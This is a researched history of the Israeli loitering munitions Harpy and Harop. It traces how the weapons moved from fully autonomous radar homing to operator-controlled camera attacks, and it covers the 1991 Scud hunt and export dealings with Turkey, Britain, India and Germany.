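# Harop's operator-controlled camera attack and the move away from full autonomy

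## How Harpy attacks radars without an operator, and what it cannot hit

Harop is an Israeli loitering munition, an armed aircraft that circles over an area and then destroys itself by diving into a target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it from Harpy, which first flew in 1989. Harpy attacks radars without an operator, using an anti-radiation seeker, a receiver that detects a radar's transmissions and steers the weapon towards their source. Harop adds two things to the original Harpy design. An electro-optical and infrared (EO/IR) camera seeker shows an operator an image and can track a chosen target, and a two-way radio datalink carries video and status to the operator and commands to the weapon. These let the operator choose a target that emits no radar signal and call off an attack.

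Oddly, the version that needs no operator came first. IAI may have put a person back into the attack because armed forces wanted to hit things that Harpy cannot find, or because foreign customers asked for an operator. Another possible reason is doubt about whether a weapon that selects its own targets can satisfy the law of war or a military's rules of engagement (its own orders on when and how its forces may attack, which can be stricter than the law). These explanations could all be true. It is also unclear how much of Harpy survived in Harop. Writers often state that Harop kept Harpy's radar homing, but IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes that smaller weapon as "the only loitering munition" with both radar-homing and camera seekers.

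### Between a missile and a drone

Harpy grew out of efforts to protect aircraft from surface-to-air missiles, which need radar to find their targets. The United States lost more than 200 aircraft to these missiles in Vietnam, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. Militaries therefore made attacking the radars a separate mission, called suppression of enemy air defences. Israel did this successfully in Lebanon in 1982 with radar-homing missiles and decoy drones. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) traces Harpy to that experience.

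Like Harpy, the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) homes on radar signals, but it spends much less time in the air. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calculate flight times for both. HARM flies at most 90 km at more than 1,200 km/h, so it is airborne for about four and a half minutes. Harpy flies up to 500 km at no more than 185 km/h, which gives at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, list nine hours for Harpy, but Boulanin and Verbruggen give that number for a later version, Harpy NG, so it probably does not describe the original.

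A loitering munition's seeker need not be more advanced than a missile's, but crews use the two weapons differently. A HARM crew must already know of a particular radar and fire at it, because a missile that finds no target in front of it soon runs out of fuel. A Harpy crew does not need this knowledge, and IAI advertises that customers can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

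Harpy is itself the weapon and never lands. Scharre and Horowitz prefer to think of it as a cruise missile that loiters over a wide area, though it looks like a small aircraft and many writers call it a drone. A reusable armed drone releases its weapons and flies home, usually with a pilot on the ground controlling both the flying and the shooting. Because Harpy is disposable, a commander can send it over defences that would put an expensive aircraft at risk.

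Brookings also compares Harpy to an airborne mine, an explosive placed in an environment to react to whatever its sensors detect. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because people who lay a mine know roughly where it will explode, though not who will set it off. The crew that launches a Harpy knows the area and the kind of radar it will attack, but not the individual target or the exact spot.

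### A mission from launch to dive

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes how a crew in a ground control centre plans the mission, programs each weapon and tests its seeker against a radar simulator. Each weapon weighs 135 kg and can be stored fuelled in a sealed container that also serves as its launcher. A truck carries 18 weapons, so a battery of three trucks can launch 54 in a coordinated attack.

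A rocket launches Harpy from its container. It then flies by itself along programmed waypoints to its patrol area, where the seeker scans for radar signals along the flight path and to the sides. When the seeker picks up a signal, the onboard computer compares it with a stored library of hostile transmitters and ranks it by priority. If the signal matches, Harpy dives almost vertically, following the transmission down. The warhead explodes just above the radar, and the blast wrecks the antenna and the equipment around it.

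If the radar's crew switches it off before the weapon arrives, Harpy can abort, which means breaking off the attack and returning to circling. The command comes from the weapon's own program. Watts and Bode quote IAI's name for the function, "Abort attack in case of target shut down". Only the loss of the signal triggers an abort, so nobody on the ground can stop a Harpy if a bus pulls up next to the radar. If no listed radar transmits during the whole mission, the weapon destroys itself over an area that its crew designated beforehand.

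People choose the patrol area, the length of the mission and the signals in the library, all before launch.

### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Specialists describe human control over a weapon by the person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. The Harpy mission illustrates the possible positions well, because every step can stay the same except what happens after the computer finds a match.

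With an **operator in the loop**, the weapon attacks only after a person selects or approves the target (older sources often say "man-in-the-loop"). A Harpy of this kind would send the match to a screen and keep circling until someone approved the attack. With an **operator on the loop**, the weapon can select and attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. The match would start the dive, and the operator would have until impact to intervene. Under **full autonomy**, the weapon selects and attacks targets after launch with no further human decision. The real Harpy works this way, and IAI's *HARPY* (2025) advertises it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and as "Fire and Forget".

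If the operator does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has failed or he is looking at another screen, an in-the-loop weapon holds its attack, while an on-the-loop weapon carries on and hits the target. The original Harpy has no datalink that would let an operator approve or stop an attack, so its crew can use neither arrangement.

Harpy needs little intelligence to attack without an operator, because checking a signal against a list is simple by modern standards. Scharre and Horowitz stress that a machine's complexity and its freedom from human control are separate matters.

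The US Department of Defense uses slightly different terms. It calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes on-the-loop weapons, whose operators can override an attack but do not have to approve it. In-the-loop weapons roughly match the department's "semi-autonomous" class, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which also describes Harpy as "arguably" autonomous under the US definition. Harpy seems to meet that definition without the qualifier.

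In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. This approach has some merit even for Harpy, because a crew that programs a small patrol area and two types of radar leaves much less to the machine than one that programs a large area and the whole radar library.

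### A radar that transmits for thirty seconds

Suppose an air-defence crew with a truck-mounted radar transmits for 30 seconds, shuts the radar down and drives away while a Harpy circles in the same area.

The seeker first picks up the signal and the computer looks for a match. If this takes five seconds, Harpy has 25 seconds left to attack before the signal stops. At 185 km/h, or about 51 metres a second, it covers roughly 1.3 km in that time. This is a crude estimate, because a steep dive adds speed, while turning and losing height use up some of the distance. If the radar is within that range, Harpy probably destroys it. If the radar is 5 km away, Harpy needs more than a minute and a half to reach it, and has gone only about a quarter of the way when the signal stops.

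At second 30 the seeker no longer has a signal to steer by, so the program aborts the attack and Harpy goes back to circling. The truck then drives away at 40 km/h and is more than 6 km away after ten minutes. Harpy may fly directly over it during that time without detecting it, because its radio receiver can't pick up a truck whose radar is off.

If the radar crew transmits again inside the patrol area while Harpy still has fuel, Harpy starts a new attack from wherever it is at that point. The crew can escape by staying silent until Harpy runs out of fuel, or by moving the radar outside the area.

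Launching many Harpys at once greatly improves the chance of hitting a radar. In a patrol area of 20 by 20 km, one Harpy with a reach of 1.3 km would threaten about 5 of the 400 square kilometres at any moment, so a radar that switched on at a random place for 30 seconds would face a risk of little more than 1 in 80. A full battery of 54, spread out evenly and with none shot down, would threaten around 280 square kilometres, or 70 per cent. That is an upper limit, but it probably explains why a battery holds so many weapons.

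A radar that escapes Harpy by staying silent cannot guide missiles, so the attack may still succeed if its aim is to get strike aircraft past the radar for an hour or two. Defense Update makes this point when it describes Harpy as holding enemy radars at risk for the whole mission. But the effect ends when the Harpies run out of fuel. The radar is still there the next day, and the attacker has to suppress it again.

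Other weapons are also designed to counter crews who switch off their radars. Northrop Grumman's *AARGM Datasheet*, for a missile that upgrades HARM, lists "Counter-emitter shutdown" among the missile's features, alongside satellite guidance and a small onboard radar. Watts and Bode quote Boaz Levy, an IAI executive, as saying that the company designed its newer Mini Harpy for fast-moving targets that "'blink' for a few seconds at a time".

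### Silent targets, moving targets and the missing look

Harpy cannot attack a non-emitting target, one that sends out no radar signal, because its only sensor, according to Watts and Bode, is a radio-frequency seeker. In the case above, Harpy loses the radar at second 30, before the truck has moved. Anything else in an air-defence unit that does not transmit, such as missile launchers and supply vehicles, is also safe from Harpy unless it is close to an antenna that Harpy hits.

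Movement is a separate problem from silence. A weapon that stored the position of the last signal could still hit a silent radar that stayed in place, but it would miss a truck that had since driven away. Militaries call a target time-critical if they can hit it only during a short period, because it moves, hides or is about to fire. Harpy can keep circling until a radar transmits, if the radar must eventually do so from inside the patrol area. Waiting doesn't help against a vehicle that moves without transmitting, so the attacker needs a sensor that can follow the vehicle itself.

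Nobody looks at the target before Harpy strikes. A match with the library identifies a type of transmitter, but it does not distinguish a real radar from a decoy that copies its signal, or show who is nearby. By the time Harpy attacks, the crew may have had no information about the area for hours. An enemy can exploit this. Brookings cites work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research on how misleading data could make an autonomous weapon crash away from its target or turn back towards its launch point.

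Harpy's lack of a visual check matters less for military radars than it would for vehicles. Radars send out fairly distinctive signals, and few civilian objects resemble them. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that loitering munitions with both an autonomous and an operator-controlled mode seem to reserve the autonomous one for attacks on air defences. Vehicles are a much more serious problem because a truck carrying missiles and a truck carrying furniture may both emit no radar signal, so a person or a system has to tell them apart some other way.

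A camera can supply the missing information, but a person or software must interpret the picture. Software was poorly suited to this when IAI was planning Harpy's successor. Even in 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that automatic target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. The practical alternative was for a person to watch the video over a datalink. In about 2006, Defense Update mentioned follow-on systems already on offer to foreign clients that would allow "visual identification and attack of targets even after they turn off their emitters". The targeting problem alone is reason enough to expect an operator, so his presence is weak evidence that anybody at IAI or among its customers had legal doubts about Harpy.

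## 1991 to 2000: the first plans for a Harpy with a camera and a datalink

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. It launched them from large trucks that could hide, stop to fire and drive away. The trucks moved and gave off almost no radio signals, the two problems that defeat Harpy. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the US Air Force's official study of the air war, Iraqi commanders probably controlled their Scud units only by landline or courier. The US-led Coalition sometimes picked up these units' weather radars but could not connect the signals with launches. A Harpy circling over western Iraq would have found very little to attack.

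### The search for the Scud launchers

Coalition aircraft made about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's missile forces, but only about 215 of these were against mobile launchers. Nearly half of all the strikes hit fixed launch sites, which Iraq never used during the war, or culverts and overpasses where a truck might have been hiding. Another 30 per cent hit factories and support facilities. On roughly 1,000 further patrols, crews looking for Scuds dropped their bombs on something else. Lailari (2001), in *HOMA*, a study of Israeli missile defence, gives a total of 4,750, but he counts planned sorties rather than strikes.

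Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed around ten more. The survey's staff could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one, although they thought a handful of kills were possible. Most crews had apparently hit decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked like launchers on an infrared or radar sensor. The US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* repeats this finding for "most, and possibly all" of the reported hits.

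Crews also struggled to find launchers when they were looking in the right place. Patrolling crews saw 42 Scud launches, but they then located the launcher well enough to release a weapon in only eight cases. The US Air Force had been warned of this problem in late 1990, when it flew several types of strike aircraft against a real Scud launcher at night. Although the crews had its exact coordinates, the launcher was "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat.

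Iraqi crews made the search harder. Rosenau's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001) explains that Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire, while Iraqi crews had cut this to under 30 minutes. The Iraqis hid launchers in gullies and under bridges, and disguised some supply vehicles as civilian buses. They also used decoys that United Nations inspectors, on the ground after the war, could not tell from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

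On 30 January 1991, US Central Command showed reporters a video of an attack by an F-15E strike aircraft and said that at least three of the vehicles in it were mobile launchers. The US Air Force survey concluded that they were far more likely to have been commercial fuel trucks. A trained person had been looking at the picture during the attack. Image quality and the time available to study the image would also limit how well an operator could identify targets through a camera on a weapon like Harpy.

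Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or about 1.5 a day. The survey's staff thought it plausible that the air patrols had caused much of this fall, though launches increased again towards the end of the war.

### Why a weapon that waits seemed to help

The main argument for loitering is that it reduces the area to search. Suppose a launcher fires and immediately drives off at 40 km/h. After one minute it could be anywhere within a circle of about 1.4 square kilometres, and after ten minutes the circle covers about 140. Harpy flies about 3 km a minute, so one already circling 3 km from the launch could arrive in about a minute, when the search area was still small. According to a US Defense Science Board assessment that the survey cites, an experienced F-15E crew had a "pretty good chance" of finding a launcher if they knew its position to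 within a kilometre or two.

A disposable weapon could also have circled directly over the launch areas. Coalition aircraft usually orbited nearby, above 15,000 feet, which the Israelis criticised during the war as too cautious.

But keeping a weapon within 3 km of every possible launch would take a lot of weapons. Each covers about 28 square kilometres, so an area of 100 by 100 km would need more than 300 in the air at once, plus replacements as they ran out of fuel. Cole (2000), in *Strategic Weapons*, a short item for the military news site StrategyPage, made much the same objection to Israeli plans for hunting launchers with drones, arguing that even a drone over enemy territory would struggle unless other intelligence first narrowed the location to "a couple of thousand meters". Keeping weapons overhead saves time, but someone still has to work out where to keep them and which truck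 is the launcher.

Israel had reason to persist because it had been one of the targets. *Air Defense* (Cole 1999) described an Israeli plan for unmanned aircraft that would loiter over enemy territory, detect a missile launch and attack the launcher before it could fire again. By August 2000 Israel wanted to attack launchers before the first shot as well. It had passed up $200 million in American funding for intercepting missiles just after launch and had instead asked the United States to fund its plan to attack launchers.

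Defense Update's *Loitering Weapons are making a Comeback* (2009) also traces Western interest in loitering weapons to the failure against the Scuds. The same failure may well have led to Harop, but neither of Cole's items on the Israeli plans mentions Harpy, and the one from 2000 describes a drone that carries a separate missile. The items establish that Israel wanted a way to hunt launchers, but not that the Israeli military asked IAI to put a camera on Harpy.

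### Cutlass, 1999

The first known proposal to change Harpy in this direction was meant for the US Navy. IAI and the American company Raytheon displayed Cutlass (Combat Uninhabited Target Locate and Strike System) at the 1999 Paris Air Show. According to Defense Update's *Israel Unveils “Harop” Loitering Anti-Missile Drone*, it combined the Harpy airframe with "advanced sensors" from Raytheon, which also made the HARM radar-homing missile. Ships would launch it to support naval operations over land.

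Cutlass would fly for six hours at 100 knots (185 km/h), with a maximum range of 1,000 km. At that speed, it would have little more than half an hour of flight left after travelling the full 1,000 km, but could circle for nearly four hours if sent only 400 km. Flight International gave the existing Harpy about two hours of loitering at 400 km.

The larger change was the datalink, which worked by line of sight at up to 150 km. Each weapon also contained a relay that could pass signals to others further away. If every link had the same 150 km limit, a ship controlling a Cutlass 400 km away would need at least two more weapons circling in between.

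Because the link needs line of sight, the earth's curvature can also interrupt it at the end of an attack. With an antenna 20 metres above the sea, a ship can keep a direct link at 150 km only if the weapon stays above roughly 1,000 metres. A Cutlass that dived at that distance would drop below the ship's radio horizon and lose contact for perhaps the last 10 to 20 seconds, depending on its speed. A second weapon circling above could maintain contact by relaying the signal. This may be one reason for putting a relay in every weapon, though the need for range is enough to explain it.

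It is unclear how much the Cutlass sensor was supposed to recognise by itself. Defense Update does not say whether software or a person watching the video would identify vehicles, or whether the sensors included a radar-homing seeker. Given the technology of the time, a person would probably have had to do most of the identification. Stanford University's *smart weapons* says that the US Air Force planned automatic target recognition for LANTIRN, a night-targeting pod that its aircraft carried in the Gulf War, but dropped the feature because the technology was not good enough. Engineers had not given up on the idea, however. The Air Force's LOCAAS, a small experimental loitering munition, relied on software to recognise vehicles, and Raytheon could have intended something similar for Cutlass.

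There is also no good explanation of why the project lapsed. Defense Update lists it among several international partnerships that "never fully matured", including the White Hawk proposal to Britain in 2005. It says only that IAI "discussed" a joint programme with Raytheon, so there may never have been a funded project to cancel. This account is equally consistent with a customer's refusal, a lack of money or a sensor that did not work.

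### The datalinked Harpy of late 2000

IAI kept pursuing the idea without its American partner. Flight International reported that the company was developing a version of Harpy with a datalink and a "dual electromagnetic/electro-optical sensor", meaning a radar-homing seeker combined with a camera. The report is undated but probably appeared in the last weeks of 2000. A second item beneath it, on a proposed IAI anti-ship missile called the B-8, refers to the magazine's issue of 17-24 October. Flight International's earlier story on the B-8 cites an issue of 19-26 September and mentions the European company EADS, which was formed in 2000. Both 17 October and 19 September fell on a Tuesday that year, as the first day of a weekly issue should.

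The plan was to launch a "squadron" of Harpys into an area chosen in advance. They would circle there as before, but a ground station or an aircraft would send them continuous updates on possible targets and set the priorities for attack.

Suppose a truck launches 18 original Harpys at three enemy radars. Each weapon ranks the signals it detects without information about what the other 17 are doing. If the radar with the highest priority switches on first, every Harpy that detects it may dive at it, leaving the other two untouched. Operators at a ground station with a datalink could send six weapons to each radar or hold some back. They could also respond to new information after launch, such as a reconnaissance aircraft's report that a missile battery had moved into the area.

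The camera was meant instead for attacking targets that emit no radar signal. In another undated report, apparently from somewhat earlier, Flight International wrote that South Korea was negotiating for about 100 more Harpys, after buying 100 in 1997 for about $50 million. The new batch could include versions with better sensors "to allow the Harpy to attack non-radiating targets". According to the same report, the existing Harpy can attack radars that have switched off, which is hard to reconcile with IAI's own description of a weapon that aborts when the signal stops. Perhaps the report mixes up the old and new versions.

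The dual sensor is good evidence that in 2000 IAI meant to keep Harpy's radar homing and add a camera. It is much weaker evidence about Harop, which IAI first showed publicly in 2009, because the company could have dropped one of the sensors in between.

### Assigning a target is not the same as approving an attack

The plan of 2000, as Flight International described it, gave the operator a more limited role than Harop did, where an operator watches video and decides whether to strike. The report describes a datalink "that will allow ground forces to allocate targets", but doesn't mention sending pictures to the ground or calling off an attack. According to a later Flight International report on a $100 million sale to China, the datalink on that version let an operator on the ground or in an aircraft "allocate the weapon to a specific emitter". The operator was therefore choosing among radars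 that Harpy could already attack on its own.

To assign a target, the operator sends the weapon a position or a signal type, along with a priority. The weapon then finds the target with its own sensors and attacks. The operator does not have to see the target, and may know about it from a satellite, another aircraft or a soldier with a radio. To approve an attack on video, however, the operator needs a picture from the weapon and enough time to judge it, and the weapon must hold its attack until the operator answers.

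The second arrangement needs a much faster datalink, because even heavily compressed video takes about a million bits per second, while a message with coordinates and a priority fits into a few hundred bits. It also takes more of the operator's time. If he spends one minute on each picture, he needs 18 minutes to approve attacks by a truckload of 18 Harpys, but he could assign targets to all 18 in a single batch. He also needs the link to last until late in the dive if he wants to stop an attack when a bus appears, whereas if he had only assigned a target, he could lose contact straight afterwards without affecting the result.

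Both arrangements can count as having an operator in the loop, because in both a person may select the target. The China version seems to qualify when someone allocates the weapon to a particular radar. The squadron of 2000 is harder to classify, because if the station sends a list of possible targets ranked by importance and each weapon picks from it, a person has influenced the choice without making it. Flight International does not say what a Harpy would do if it detected a radar that nobody had assigned, or if the datalink failed. If it went back to hunting by itself, the operator made a fully autonomous weapon more efficient but was not required for an attack.

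A camera changes this only if an operator watches its video. In principle it could have helped without an operator, for example by keeping a radar's antenna in view after the signal stopped, so that the weapon could finish its dive. IAI probably moved towards live video because software could not yet reliably recognise trucks that were not transmitting, whether or not the company had planned for this in 2000.

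### What the plans were for

The stated purposes are all military. Cutlass was meant to support naval operations over land, the datalink to let ground forces allocate targets, and the new sensor to allow attacks on targets that do not transmit. None of the reports on Cutlass or the new Harpy mentions the law of war, civilians or any discomfort with a weapon that attacks by itself.

That omission is weak evidence, because the Flight International items are only a few sentences each and trade reporters write about range and price more readily than about legal reviews. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, which addresses the same problem, proposes a system in which sensors would track enemy forces "as well as civilians who might be put at risk". Software would filter out most false targets, and human controllers would then look at detailed images of the rest and decide whether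 to attack. This is much closer to approving an attack on video than anything in the Harpy reports.

A legal obstacle to Harpy in these years concerned its range rather than operator control. Cole (1999), in *Peace Time*, reported that the United States had wanted to use Harpy in the Kosovo War but decided against it for several reasons, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. With a 32 kg warhead and a range of 500 km or more, Harpy could count as a banned cruise missile even though it carried no nuclear weapon. Cole's details are doubtful. In the 1999 item, the Americans wanted Harpy for reconnaissance, although it had no camera, whereas Cole (2000), in *Warplanes*, says only that the Air Force wanted to use it and describes it as a fire-and-forget weapon.

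If the treaty was an obstacle, adding a camera and an operator would not have removed it, because the treaty restricted range and launch from the ground. Launching from a ship would have avoided the restriction. IAI and Raytheon showed the ship-launched Cutlass in the same month the Kosovo War ended. They may have had the treaty in mind, but a weapon meant for the US Navy would need to work from ships anyway.

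The US Congress, which Israel asked to pay for hunting launchers, had a different worry. According to Cole, it hesitated because a system that could destroy a launcher before it fired could also attack many other kinds of target. That flexibility presumably appealed to a company trying to sell weapons.

Foreign buyers were involved from the start. The only prospective users these reports name for a Harpy with new sensors are the US Navy and South Korea, and the only buyer they name for the datalinked version is China. Israel's interest in hunting missile launchers is well documented, but there is no comparable report of an Israeli order for the new Harpy. Military demand is therefore hard to separate from export demand at this stage, because IAI was advertising largely to meet the needs of foreign armed forces.

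## 2001 to 2012: what Turkey, Britain, India and Germany asked for

IAI had planned a Harpy with a camera and a datalink by 2000, so the original idea did not come from the customers it dealt with over the next twelve years. One of them could still have paid for the design or insisted that an operator approve every attack. Turkey, Britain, India and Germany all considered the new weapon, and their dealings with IAI are the best available evidence of how far export demand explains its development.

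### Turkey's doubtful launch order

Turkey already used the original Harpy. Arie Egozi, who covered Israel for Flight International, reported that Turkey had bought 108, with options for more, and had received half. His report is undated but probably from before 2005. He had no details of the Turkish weapons, but he wrote that IAI had by then fitted a datalink to Harpy and that newer versions carried both a radar-homing seeker and a camera. IAI was developing that combination in 2000, so it seems to have built it within a few years. Turkey was an obvious customer because it had options on more Harpys.

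Several writers state that Turkey placed the first order for Harop in 2005. DefenceTalk's *Israeli HAROP attack drones*, a military forum post, copies a text saying that the Turkish air force had ordered two batteries of 24 Harops each. The text has a 2004 copyright notice from a Swiss company, DAPSS. If the notice is right, the story was circulating before the year of the supposed order. The Asian Defence, a blog, wrote in February 2009 that Turkey "reportedly" placed the launch order in 2005, and the reference page *Israel Aerospace Industries IAI Harop* calls Turkey only an "alleged" launch customer. None of the three gives a price, a contract date or a named official.

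Two other reports are hard to reconcile with a firm order. Egozi wrote in *Deal with IAI is jettisoned and Elop reconnaissance pod appears under threat* that the Turkish defence ministry had recently cancelled a follow-on deal for more Harpys, and that IAI refused to comment. This report is also undated, but is probably from between late 2005 and 2007. Defense Update then reported that the ministry was still considering Harop at the end of 2008, as an addition to its Harpys, which would be unlikely if it already had 48 Harops on order.

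The cancelled deal and the supposed launch order may be the same deal. Egozi describes the cancelled weapons as additional anti-radiation drones, which sounds like the original Harpy. But the forum text calls Harop "Harpy-2", and a reporter could easily have described an order for Harpy-2s as a second Harpy order. If they are the same, Turkey agreed to buy 48 Harops in about 2004, cancelled a year or two later, and looked at the weapon again in 2008. That fits all the reports, though no source says so. A simpler possibility is that Turkey negotiated but never ordered any Harops.

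The cancellation probably had little to do with the weapon. According to Egozi, Turkey was also close to ending a $35 million contract for Israeli reconnaissance cameras, and a planned purchase of Israeli satellites had stalled. His Israeli sources were worried about the Turkish market as a whole.

Even if the Turkish order was real, it would not show that Turkey shaped the design. The forum post describes an operator who could direct the weapon at a target seen by the camera or send it to search elsewhere, but it mentions no Turkish requirement for either function and no Turkish development money. An unsourced passage in the same post describes Cutlass, the version that IAI and Raytheon proposed in 1999, as requiring an operator to confirm each target and approve the attack. If this is accurate, the idea of operator approval is several years older than any Turkish order, but the passage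 may describe Cutlass in light of later designs.

In 2004 and 2005 the United States objected to Israeli work on Harpys that IAI had sold to China in the 1990s. It is unclear whether that work involved the datalink. The dispute does not seem to have stopped IAI from offering a datalinked version elsewhere, because its partner MBDA was showing one in London in 2005.

### White Hawk and the preference for a British team

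The British requirement came out of the Indirect Fire Precision Attack programme, which was meant to give the army accurate weapons against targets beyond its gunners' sight. MBDA, a European missile manufacturer, later wrote that the "potential need" for a loitering munition became apparent during the programme's assessment phase, which ended in 2005. That year the Ministry of Defence set up a Loitering Munition Capability Demonstration to see what industry could offer. The forum user theoderich reproduces MBDA's announcement in *Großbritannien stellt "Fire Shadow" außer Dienst*.

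Two of the three candidates for a British Army weapon were Israeli aircraft offered by British or European companies. MBDA offered White Hawk. Defense Update's *DSEi-2005 Exhibition Review*, a report from London's arms fair, describes it as a version of IAI's "E-Harpy", and the same website later treated White Hawk as another name for Harop. The British company Ultra offered BLADE, an armed version of the Israeli Sparrow drone. Think Defence's *Fire Shadow Loitering Munition* lists a third bid, from Thales and the German company Rheinmetall, for a weapon that could loiter for four hours and had a range of 200 km.

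According to Defense Update, MBDA was a finalist, but White Hawk lost because the ministry insisted on an "all British" team. The ministry gave an £8.4 million contract for a demonstrator to Systems Development, which worked with the small British firm Blue Bear. In September 2007 MBDA returned with a new weapon, Fire Shadow, and a new team that included Blue Bear but not IAI.

"British" was a loose term here, since MBDA's team included the British subsidiaries of Thales, which is French, and Lockheed Martin, which is American. Where the engineers worked and who controlled the design probably mattered most. In December 2005, two months after MBDA presented White Hawk, the government published a Defence Industrial Strategy that aimed to keep the skills for guided weapons in Britain. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2013* (2014) says that officials behind the policy had recognised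 that there was too little work to sustain those skills, and that they wanted British forces to be able to fight without interference from other states. A weapon that depended on Israel for parts and software would have been awkward for both reasons.

Only Defense Update gives this reason for White Hawk's defeat, but it fits with the ministry later buying most of its guided weapons from MBDA without competition. White Hawk's failure is therefore poor evidence of whether the British Army liked the weapon or how it wanted an operator to control it.

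### What Britain required of the operator

Operator control was a written requirement for Fire Shadow. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2012* (2013) lists 24 key performance measures for the weapon, and the first is "Man In The Loop Operation". Others cover attacks on moving targets, operation in darkness and the quality of the image sent to the operator. An operator would need all of these to decide on an attack from video, so the first measure was clearly more than a formality.

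The auditors also record that the loitering munition was for "the most complex targets", where the ministry wanted an operator in the loop both to make sure that the mission succeeded and to limit harm to people and property nearby. These aims overlap, because an operator who looks at a truck before the weapon dives may spare a furniture delivery driver and avoid wasting the weapon on the wrong truck.

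MBDA gave a narrower reason in its 2007 announcement, which Think Defence also quotes. It wrote that the operator was there "to meet complex rules of engagement" and could divert the weapon at the last moment if non-combatants appeared near the target. MBDA is the first manufacturer in this history to name rules of engagement as a reason for putting an operator in control of a loitering munition.

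Britain is nonetheless unlikely to be the reason Harop has an operator. MBDA wrote about Fire Shadow after its partnership with IAI on White Hawk had failed, and the auditors' list is later still. Britain may have had the same requirement in 2005, but no published version from that year is known. The forum text with the 2004 copyright notice already describes Harop as "operator-controlled", which would mean IAI chose this before the British demonstration programme began. At most, Britain could have reassured IAI that there was a market for what it had already chosen.

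Britain also wanted to be able to call off attacks by weapons other than loitering munitions. The auditors list a similar requirement for Brimstone 2, an ordinary missile that British aircraft fire at vehicles. The user had to be able to abort an engagement after launch. The ministry could have wanted this without worrying about drones that pick their own targets, because a pilot might fire at a car and then see a child run towards it.

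### How Fire Shadow ended

MBDA first fired Fire Shadow in April 2008 at the Aberporth range in Wales. According to Flight International, that flight was pre-programmed and ended in a sharp attack manoeuvre, so it did not test the operator's role. A flight at Vidsel in Sweden demonstrated the datalink in November 2010. Flight International (2011), citing MBDA, reported that an operator selected and hit a representative target at the same range in May 2011. This was the first demonstration of the function at the top of the ministry's list, and it came more than three years after the first flight.

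The weapon's advertised performance also fell. In 2007 MBDA advertised a range of more than 150 km and about ten hours of loitering, but its 2011 data sheet, *Fire Shadow Weapon System*, gives about 100 km and six hours. David Hambling, in *Frontline Tech*, an article for the British military news site Forces News, calls Fire Shadow similar to Harop in size and capability. The comparison is fair for size and endurance, but IAI was advertising a range of 1,000 km for Harop.

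The ministry planned to have 25 weapons ready for use by March 2012, as a start-up capability for operations in Afghanistan. MBDA delivered the first batch on time. In a demonstration that June, the hardware met the performance measures, but the success rate was "lower than desired", according to the National Audit Office. The official in charge decided not to send the weapon to Afghanistan because it was not mature enough. A year later the auditors reported that the ministry had missed the in-service date but that the weapon was on course to meet all 24 measures, including the one for operator control.

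By March 2012 the ministry had spent £207 million on the loitering munition. Assessment accounted for £100 million, and demonstration and manufacture for £107 million, against the £96 million originally approved for that stage. At the exchange rates of the time, the total was more than $300 million, about three times the value of the first Harop sale that IAI announced. The comparison favours Harop because the British figure includes development costs, while IAI had already developed Harop before the sale. Still, Britain paid a high price for a domestic design that never entered service. The Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report and Accounts 2017–18* records a loss of £95.5 million from the cancellation, less than half of what the ministry had spent, and does not explain the difference.

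There is no sign that operator control caused the failure. Think Defence mentions delays in 2013, reportedly caused by uncertainty about how the army would use the weapon. Janes, a military publisher quoted by both Think Defence and theoderich, attributes the programme's end to a search for savings. The requirement remained after the programme ended. In 2024 the ministry asked industry about a new loitering weapon with a range of at least 60 km. It wanted a user to be able to break off an attack and then attack the same target or a different one.

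### India and the unnamed customer

India may have been the first to buy a version with a camera. In his early report on Turkey, Egozi mentioned a recent Harpy deal with India that was "said to include" some advanced versions. He did not specify which, but the advances he went on to describe were the datalink and the camera. This evidence is about as thin as that for Turkey's launch order, yet later writers took up the Turkish story and largely ignored the Indian one.

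India was reportedly in talks about Harop itself by 2007. IAI first showed the weapon in public in February 2009, at a seminar in India before the Aero India air show. According to The Asian Defence, an image of Harop was "tucked into a corner" of a presentation by Yair Ramati, an IAI marketing executive. Defense Update reported at about the same time that IAI was negotiating with both India and Turkey. It also described India's interest as part of a procurement programme worth more than $1 billion, which must have covered much more than Harop.

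Later in 2009 IAI announced a contract worth more than $100 million to supply Harop to a foreign country it did not name. *Israel Aerospace Industries IAI Harop* lists a 2009 Indian agreement for ten weapons at $100 million, and many readers would conclude that India was the customer.

India was probably the unnamed buyer, but the matching price is weaker evidence than it looks. If IAI announced a sale of about $100 million without naming the buyer, and India was known to be negotiating, a writer could have assumed that India was the buyer and reported that price for its purchase. The figure would then have come from IAI's announcement and could not confirm who the buyer was. An Indian contract notice or budget document with the same value would settle the question, but none seems to be public. Turkey was also negotiating in early 2009, and other customers may have held talks that the press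 never reported.

Flight International reported instead that IAI had signed a contract to supply Harop to the German army. This looks like a misreading of IAI's announcement, which describes the $100 million sale first and then begins a new paragraph about Germany with the word "Separately". That paragraph mentions an approved requirement, money already spent on adaptation and another contract planned for later in the year, but no German order for Harop.

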